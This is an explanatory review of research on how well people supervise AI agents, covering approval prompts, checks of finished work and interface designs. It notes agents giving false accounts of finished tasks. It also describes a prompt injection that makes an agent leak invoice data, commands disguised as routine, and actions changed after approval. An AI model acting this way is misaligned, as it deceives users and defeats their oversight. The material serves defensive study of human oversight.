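| Situation | Chance of harm | Loss | Chance of catching it | Benefit per prompt | Reading time worth spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 50% | $0.25 | 20 seconds |
| Safer agent | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 50% | $0.025 | 2 seconds |
| Tired reader | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 10% | $0.05 | 4 seconds |
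| Company database with no backup | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | 50% | $25 | 33 minutes |
| Parent paying for museum tickets | 1 in 50 | $80 | 90% | $1.44 | 1 minute 55 seconds |

In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each, which would cost 10 cents here. At that cost, reading is worthwhile only if more than one request in 2,500 is harmful, which is true in the starting case but not with the safer agent. Users therefore have a good reason to read less when an agent is safer, even though each remaining harmful request is just as damaging.

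Tiredness has a similar effect, because a user who expects to catch only 10% of harmful requests gains little by reading them, so she reads less and catches even fewer. The formula leaves out the time she loses when she refuses a safe command and has to sort out the result. If reading leads to such refusals, reading is worth less than the table indicates.

Users don't know the chance of harm, and they can learn as little about it from a run of harmless requests as from a run of successful tasks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user has a 74% chance of seeing no harmful requests in 300 prompts. Even if one in 100 is harmful, that chance is still about 5%.

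Risk also varies widely between requests, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that of 100 requests, 90 are to view files or run tests, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $500 loss. The other ten are to delete, send or pay for something, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the same loss. The average risk per request is still about 1 in 1,000. Reading all 100 for 20 seconds each costs $25 of the user's time and prevents about $25 in expected losses. Reading only the ten risky requests costs $2.50 and prevents almost as much.

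This supports the habit, common among the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, of looking harder at requests to write or delete. The habit works only if the user can tell at a glance which requests are risky. "npm run analyze" would be among the 90 that get less scrutiny, so attackers have good reason to make their commands look just as routine.

The parent paying for the tickets has an easier job because the page shows a date, a number of people and a price, and she knows what all three should be. Someone using an agent for office work may have to approve a line of code that finds and deletes every temporary file. Anthropic says that people without technical training shouldn't have to judge such commands, and it built its agent for general office work to run inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. Anthropic's experiment with testers therefore concerns people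 who should be better than average at reading commands.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Reading an approval prompt is worth less to a user who wouldn't pay for all the damage. Suppose the user in the starting case is a freelance developer who would bear only $50 of the $500 loss, while her client would bear the rest. Reading is then worth 2.5 cents to her, or 2 seconds of her time, but it is still worth 20 seconds if the client's loss is counted too. If reading properly takes 8 seconds, she has a financial reason to skip it, even though she and her client would be better off overall if she read the prompt.

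People's incentives also affect how carefully they read. An employee on an hourly wage loses no money by reading slowly, but she may have a deadline, and her manager can see late work more easily than a careful refusal. Anthropic's testers were an extreme case because they would have lost nothing if the command had run. Only professional pride or the wish to do well in an evaluation gave them a reason to read. Their 13.6% may reflect those incentives as much as human attention.

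Ordinary users make decisions like this about other people's information. An agent helping a parent organise a school trip might ask to upload her contacts to a booking site. If the site misuses them, dozens of other families may get unwanted calls. She might read the request carefully out of consideration for them, but her own expected loss is small.

Making users pay for more of the damage would give them a stronger reason to read approval prompts. It wouldn't help with a prompt like "python3 setup.py" if they can't see what the file contains, because reading the prompt wouldn't make them more likely to catch the harm, however much they stood to lose.

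## How well do people check work an agent reports as finished?

Users who turn off approval prompts, or click through them, may not look properly at an agent's work until it is done. They can then take as long as they like, because the page has stopped changing and the agent isn't waiting for an answer. But nothing requires them to check, and some defects produce no error message to show where to start. When researchers planted such defects in an agent's code, programmers fixed 28 of 71 before handing the code in.

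### Code that passed its checks

The experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants aged 19 to 35. Six rated themselves beginners in the programming language Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as totalling members' charges or building a waiting list for a class. The agent wrote its solution straight into the file. Its code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two.

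Before handing in a solution, participants had to run hidden checks on it, which detected none of the silent defects. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The researchers counted a defect as caught only if the participant fixed it. One participant did nothing on their last task, so there are 71 results instead of 72.

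Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairs take time, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped people find the defect. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% versus 43%), presumably reading or thinking. Eye-tracking and heart-rate data didn't reliably distinguish successes from misses.

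Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were very small. People who often gave agents long tasks did not do measurably better than people who rarely did, which supports the idea that knowing the task matters more than experience with agents.

The study doesn't report how often participants changed code that was already correct, so some of those who caught defects may have been suspicious of everything.

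### Tests that can't expose the defect

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking of their own. With one of the planted defects, for example, they could test the code and learn nothing about what was wrong with it.

The task was to combine overlapping classes in the same room into one block of time. Classes that run back to back don't overlap, so they had to stay separate. The agent's code merged them anyway because it tested whether a class started at or before the end of the previous one ("<=") instead of before the end ("<"). The tests in this table are invented, but the defect comes from the study.

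| Test | Correct code | Defective code | Exposes the defect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30, same room | One block, 9:00–10:30 | One block, 9:00–10:30 | No |
| 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00, same room | Two blocks | Two blocks | No |
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30, different rooms | Two blocks | Two blocks | No |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, same room | Two blocks | One block, 9:00–11:00 | Yes |

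The first three tests are sensible, but correct and defective code both pass them, so they can't reveal this defect. To find it, a participant has to think of the fourth test and notice that 9:00–11:00 is the wrong answer. Only one of the 12 participants who received this code fixed it. The group's average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.08 out of 5.

By contrast, nine of 12 participants fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A $50 charge followed by a $50 refund should leave a total of zero, and most people know what a refund should do. Success rates for the other four defects fell between these two, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects.

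The researchers also traced how far each person's checking got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant. Many people reran the example that came with the task, or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five tasks, participants had the proof on their screens and didn't realise it.

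### More careful after a failure, but perhaps not for long

People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to make people less careful again.

This comparison is fragile because the 11 results come from only six people. The two groups also had a different mix of tasks, although the difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The counts are slightly uncertain too. The paper reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, or 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to only 13 successes. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 2 of 11.

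There is better evidence that people improved after seeing their results. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and they were better at recognising it. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Someone using an agent at home has no researcher to mark their work and less reason to suspect a trap.

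### Confident either way

When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw their first-round results, even though many learned that they had been wrong.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide to whether they had caught the defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when people caught it and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point higher for the one they caught. But people gave these ratings after checking, and finding a defect probably makes people feel thorough, which may explain part of the difference.

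In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found the same problem in an experiment that also measured false alarms. They gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, so that a computer can check it. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was right.

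Participants caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6. They could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones a little, and they leaned towards accepting. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to spot an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

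One incorrect assertion was about a function that lists the items two lists have in common. It worked unless an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong. To spot the mistake, they had to think of an unusual case that nothing on the screen suggested, as with the back-to-back classes.

Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. People judged less accurately when an explanation left out part of what the assertion required than when it was complete, yet they felt more confident than people who had no explanation. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience improved accuracy, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* did. The tasks may explain the difference, since skilled programmers have more chance to use their skill when they can run and edit the code.

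### Pizza, recipes and aquarium passes

Someone checking what an agent did on the web usually has a trace to read instead of code to test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology firm and already knew about agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, which encouraged them to leave the agent alone and come back to it. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

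| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | An extra item was missing from the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the price of a child's ticket |

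These error rates are for the person and the agent together. We can't calculate the share of mistakes participants caught without knowing how many they corrected along the way.

One person whose agent got a pizza order wrong had read the agent's trace and believed it. The trace listed three items, but the cart held only two, and a glance at the cart would have exposed the mistake. Users on Reddit have also complained about such false reports.

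The aquarium error was harder to see. If the agent guesses $20 for a ticket that costs $28, its total for four visits is $32 too low, but the arithmetic is correct. In six attempts, the agent guessed the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. The researchers didn't count the assumption as an error unless a participant had specified otherwise, so 10 of 12 is a lenient score.

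Participants found the trace long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* summary was a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. The *specification* was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to judge three finished answers, two of them wrong.

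| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time | Average preference (1 = best of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s | 2.08 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s | 2.17 |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s | 2.75 |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict. The specification ranked first for accuracy and preference, but people also took the longest with it, which may be why they caught more errors. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the flowchart's tasks may have been harder to catch. The original trace was the least popular display, with an average rank of 3.00, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

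### Finding errors faster without finding more

The third study tested a new interface that linked a specification to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
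| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction, because d tends to come out too large in small samples:

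g = J × (difference between averages ÷ standard deviation), where J ≈ 1 − 3/(4m − 1)

and m is the total number of observations minus two. In the third row of the table, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.35, which gives 0.88. The row covers 22 judgments, so J is 0.96 and g is 0.85. By the usual labels, that is a large effect. *Estimation in meta‐analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference* cautions that these labels may not suit every field, and cites a stricter scale for the social sciences of 0.41, 1.15 and 2.70.

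The small gain in accuracy came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer right answers, two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each interface.

The new interface also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary trace, people were much surer when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64), so doubt was a useful sign of error. With the new interface, the two figures were almost the same (4.71 and 4.82). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused this. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even when the agent wrongly reported it as met.

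Twelve people are too few to settle any of these results. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for speed includes the possibility of no change, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. One person could also contribute several judgments to the same row, so a couple of overconfident participants could account for much of the effect.

### What people accept as proof

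In both the coding and the browser studies, people accepted wrong results after seeing apparent signs of success. One programmer ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In the second Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, but an agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still misread a price.

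A passed check is strong evidence that work is correct only if defective work would usually fail it. Suppose 20% of finished tasks have a defect, and a check passes all correct work. If it also passes 90% of defective work, a pass lowers the chance of a defect only to 18%. If it passes only 10% of defective work, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. The user sees the same pass in both cases. Checking whether the agent's process looks sensible is usually more like the weaker check, because agents that get things wrong mostly follow sensible-looking processes too.

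People catch some errors by reading through the agent's process. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required it to do. An outline of the work can show that a step is missing but not that a step was done badly, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with the flowchart.

People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants verified things with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and participants often missed an error elsewhere in the task. Similarly, people watching Operator looked only at the product it had selected. Looking for a case where the work fails would be a better test, but people seem to do this mainly once they are suspicious. Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers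 thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had.

People may be less suspicious of work that looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, the chatbot produced a document, app, piece of code or similar output. These users gave more detailed instructions than users in the other conversations, but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1). Anthropic acknowledges that users may have tested the output outside the conversation, or that accuracy may have mattered less for what they were making.

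Developers can also mistake repeated evidence for independent evidence. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when an AI writes both the code and its tests, the user has to check whether the tests capture what she wanted. If the agent's code merges back-to-back classes, its test may require the merge too, even if the user wanted them kept separate. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the result more if they agree. Agreement helps if the agents make different mistakes, but both can easily misread an unclear request in the same way.

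*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that errors usually came to light only when users actively inspected the work. But only 25% of developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of more than 100, said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though this figure doesn't measure how often that happened.

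There is less evidence about how well people check finished work outside programming and web research. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 12 graduate students and four financial analysts used agents to complete spreadsheet tasks. They met only about half of the requirements, whether the agent did everything at once or paused after each step. Some of the shortfall may be unfinished work rather than missed errors. One participant trusted the step-by-step agent more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it. Another said, "even though I was checking it manually, I still trusted it more". Checking can therefore increase trust in an agent even when the results are hardly any better.

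### When the user changes her mind

Users sometimes decide what counts as a correct result only after seeing one. The parent might ask for Saturday tickets, notice that they are for nine in the morning, and realise that she wanted the afternoon. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this "criteria drift": people need criteria to judge an AI's output, but judging the output helps them work out their criteria.

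Participants in the first Magentic-UI study often refined or changed their requests partway through a task. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the list they had requested. Three people noticed that an aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring as requests changed. They expect that people will still need to review agents' work as models improve, partly because even a faultless agent can't follow a preference its user hasn't discovered yet.

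Experiments that plant errors mostly avoid this problem by using tasks with a fixed answer. Even so, the researchers realised partway through the second study that "insufficient information" was a fair verdict on some tasks. In the third study, three participants said they would have changed the agent's assumptions if they had been doing the task for themselves. A catch rate measured against a fixed answer leaves out these disagreements, which may be a large part of what people check for in everyday use.

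People can also let an error pass by changing their standard for the work. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". An observer can't easily tell whether that was a sensible judgement or a way of avoiding more work. Five recipes are enough for choosing a starter, but the missing one matters if the user needs to warn a guest with a fish allergy.

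## Which interface changes help users catch more mistakes?

People miss an agent's mistakes for different reasons, so an interface change that addresses one reason may do nothing for another. A tired user might pay more attention if she got fewer approval prompts, but she still couldn't judge "python3 setup.py" without knowing what the file does. Researchers have tested several changes, though some measured whether people liked a change rather than whether it helped them catch more mistakes.

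*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026. Sixteen of the products let users limit what an agent could reach, for example to a single folder. Fifteen asked for approval during a task, and 14 let users write rules in advance. None asked users to label the data they trusted, although researchers had published eight papers on that idea. There were also five papers on having a model check each action against the user's original request, but none of the products did this.

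The review argues that every approach trades the user's effort against her safety. Approval prompts protect her well if she reads them, but they demand the most work. Limits on what the agent may do are less tiring, but they tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and no product had a systematic way to take permissions back. These are judgements, not measurements. The review also says that screening by risk, in which software decides which actions to ask the user about, had "zero production adoption", but that is out of date. Anthropic's coding agent now screens actions by default, and OpenAI's Codex has an automated reviewer.

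### Ask less often

Users can see fewer approval prompts if software handles harmless actions or if they set rules beforehand. Yan compared both methods with ordinary approval in a study of 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, from sorting morning emails to an airport trip. The user's requests required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond the requests, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling, or by reading her bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Yan counted an overreaching action as blocked if the participant refused it or a rule stopped it.

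One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions in advance, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group set rules before starting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
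| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. Their adjusted gap with the first group was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Their gap with the second group was 14.5 points, which was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group partway through, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the gap with the first group was 25 points among those randomly assigned.

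The rules blocked so little mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Both requests for private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Their "ask" rules then prompted people to review 199 overreaching actions, and they approved 133.

It's unclear why they approved two-thirds of these when the first group approved only 40%. The most cautious people may have seen fewer prompts because they chose "never". But that can't explain all of it, because 60% of overreaching actions in this group went ahead, even counting those that "never" blocked. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful.

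Some overreaching actions were welcome. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would want. Excluding that action, the three groups' approval rates when asked were 32%, 40% and 61%, so the order of the groups doesn't change.

In the second group, the model had passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so seven of their ten prompts deserved refusal, compared with seven of 18 in the first group. Surprisingly, they still didn't refuse a larger share. They did finish 22 seconds sooner, and 97% of the necessary actions went ahead, compared with 94% in the first group. Asking less often might still help a developer who gets hundreds of prompts a day, since 18 are probably too few to tire anyone.

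All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings didn't reliably differ, so you couldn't tell from the ratings which design protected users least.

### Ask at a better moment

If users check an agent's work only at the end, a mistake in the first step may waste everything after it, but checking every step leaves them little reason to use the agent. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. Most checked whether the work looked right, then searched for the first wrong step, corrected it and had the agent redo everything from there. The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time.

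For example, in a simplified version of the shopping task, the agent takes eight steps. Each step has an 87.5% chance of being right and takes 20 seconds to redo.

chance of an error in the first four steps = 1 − 0.875⁴ ≈ 41%

Without a check at the halfway point, such an error wastes the last four steps, or 80 seconds. The check therefore saves about 0.41 × 80 = 33 seconds on average, and is worth making if it takes less than that. With an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, it would save only 3 seconds.

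Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Most of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which the checks shortened by about 29%. The checks made tasks 4.5% longer when the error came late.

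Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred checks during the task, and the same share agreed that the checks reduced errors. This is only their opinion, because the researchers compared times and preferences but not the share of errors people caught. A check saves time only if the user recognises the mistake. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, so participants also had good reason to look for one. In the spreadsheet study described earlier, people did no better when the agent paused after each step.

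People can also misjudge when checks are needed. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at those. A schedule based only on time also won't necessarily put a check before a payment, which may take a few seconds and be impossible to reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. For the parent buying museum tickets, the best time for a check is after the agent has chosen a date and before it pays.

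### Show the consequence instead of the command

Even a well-timed approval prompt can lack the evidence a user needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. She has approved the auditor, and the file name looks harmless. To see the problem, she would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

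Researchers designed a prompt that shows the user her original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement of the combined effect, which begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". She can open the recorded events behind the statement. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the action breaks her instruction, so she still has to decide that herself.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different prompt. In the table, sensitivity is calculated from each group's pooled answers, as if they came from one reviewer.

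| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Median time | Workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, original instruction and a log of events | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

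With the fuller prompts, people got better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and became more willing to refuse, with the criterion falling from 0.75 to 0.19. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts but arranged them differently. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the new design, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The arrangement may have helped, but 20 people per group are too few to be sure.

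The best prompt took 17 seconds longer to answer than the plainest one, which costs 21 cents at $45 an hour. If a harmful request would cost $500, the extra catches save more than the extra reading costs only when more than about one request in 730 is harmful. It would therefore make sense to use the best prompt for sending, paying and deleting, but not for every file the agent opens. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and nobody knows how carefully they would have read if only one in a thousand had been.

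The consequence statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the statement. Everyone in the experiment saw correct statements, but the software that produces them can miss violations. In a separate test without people, it recognised 107 of 120 violations. When some of the agent's activity went unrecorded, it recognised only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. An incomplete statement could reassure a user who relies on it, which Hossain and colleagues say still needs testing.

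### Tie the approval to one exact payment

Even a clear approval prompt offers little protection if the agent can write it, or can change the action after the user approves it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a system that prevents both. Without such a system, an agent with approval to pay a museum $80 for a parent's four tickets could change the amount before paying.

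1. The agent sends the payment request to a gateway, a separate program that it can't control. The gateway records the payee, the amount and every other detail in a standard form, and calculates a short digital fingerprint from them.
2. The gateway writes the approval prompt from this record and shows it on the parent's phone. Anything the agent has to say about the payment appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
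3. The parent approves with a passkey, a digital key stored on her phone. The phone signs the fingerprint, so her approval covers this payment and no other.
4. The gateway makes the payment it recorded, once. If the agent comes back with $800 or a different payee, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

The parent can also tick "allow similar", which lets the agent make further payments only to the same payee, up to a set amount and for a limited time and number of uses. European payment rules similarly require banks to tie a customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee.

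Steps 3 and 4 don't depend on the user's attention. The researchers tested attacks that changed an action's details after the user approved it. These attacks worked every time when the approval wasn't tied to a specific action, and never worked against the researchers' system. In four of the eight existing agent-building packages where they could measure this, an action could still be changed after approval.

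Step 2 works only if the user reads the prompt, and the researchers tested it with simulated approvers and 15 language models, not people. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's prompt. They refused no harmless requests with the agent's description but 16% with the gateway's prompt, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. When the agent's explanation was on the screen, a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote let through 54% of attacks with either prompt.

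The results on fatigue are simulated too. The researchers assumed that each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next one. With their central settings, attacks succeeded 35% of the time if the system asked about everything, 62% if it asked about nothing, and 31% if it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed under other assumptions, so a designer can't use these figures to decide how often to ask a real person.

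When a decision applies only to one exact action, a refusal can leave unclear what else the user wants to rule out. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the parent refuses an $80 payment to a reseller because she doesn't want to use resellers, the agent might reasonably propose a different reseller. The study recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

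### Let users reconstruct what happened

Peng and Li designed AgentTrace to let people review an agent's actions after it has finished. The prototype has five views. A timeline groups the actions into readable steps, and a map shows the files, passwords, websites and other resources the agent touched. A third view shows which permissions the agent used, and a fourth links each action to its trigger, such as the user's request or an instruction in an add-on. The fifth lists everything that will remain on the computer, including installed software and scheduled tasks.

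Twelve people who had not taken part in the interviews reviewed three scenarios with AgentTrace and with an ordinary summary and simplified log. In one scenario, the agent successfully automated a task but also opened a network connection and left a program running in the background.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
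| Risky actions identified (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of clean-up plan (0–4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.4 | 5.8 |

People detected 76% of the planted risks with AgentTrace, compared with 42% with the summary. With the summary, they noticed obvious things such as installed software but often missed changed settings and programs left running. Their clean-up plans were also vague, such as uninstalling the agent, while with AgentTrace they named particular files and scheduled tasks.

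However, the researchers didn't count how many harmless actions people flagged as risky. They also built the scenarios around the same problems as the interface, which can highlight potentially risky actions, so it may have pointed participants towards the answers. Each person saw every scenario twice, once with each display. Varying the order stops this from favouring one display overall, but some people already knew a scenario when they used AgentTrace.

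AgentTrace did better than the redesigned Magentic-UI display, which made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers. This may be partly because AgentTrace was compared with a short summary that left things out, while the Magentic-UI redesign was compared with a full trace. Hossain and colleagues also found a bigger gain from adding missing facts than from rearranging facts people already had.

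AgentTrace was also a mock-up that assumed complete records. If a real agent makes a change that its software fails to log, none of the five views will show it. The user also looks only after the agent has finished, so finding a risky action helps her only if she can still do something about it.

### Make actions reversible

If an action is reversible, a user who misses a mistake beforehand can still correct it afterwards. Yan suggests a short countdown for such actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user has cancelled. The user can also undo the action later. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems make it clearer which actions can be undone.

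Neither study tested whether this prevents harm, but there is good reason to think it does, because people are often much better at noticing damage than at predicting it. In the reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, users noticed 83% of the damage immediately. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful deletions and its user refuses 14, roughly the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. If she immediately notices 83% of the remaining 86 and can restore the files, she undoes another 71, leaving 15 that do lasting harm.

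That estimate is optimistic, because people can't report damage they never noticed. Undo also uses storage and sometimes takes time, and it can't reverse every action. For example, a stranger who has seen the parent's home address may remember it. A countdown helps only if she is there to see it. She may also read prompts less carefully once she knows she can undo things. That is sensible for a deleted file, but dangerous if she wrongly assumes she can undo a payment.

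### Make people stop and think

Other changes aim at the user's habits. A cognitive forcing function makes users think before they can continue, for instance by having them answer a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI-written plans, which seem a good place for it because Anthropic's users reject plans much more often than single commands. In the study, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

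Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the "what if" question may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful than looking for assumptions, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the exercises that reduced overreliance the most often frustrated people.

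Such a question might lead the parent to check whether the museum is open on Saturday, as her agent's plan assumes. But the experiment involved writing, not agents that buy things or delete files.

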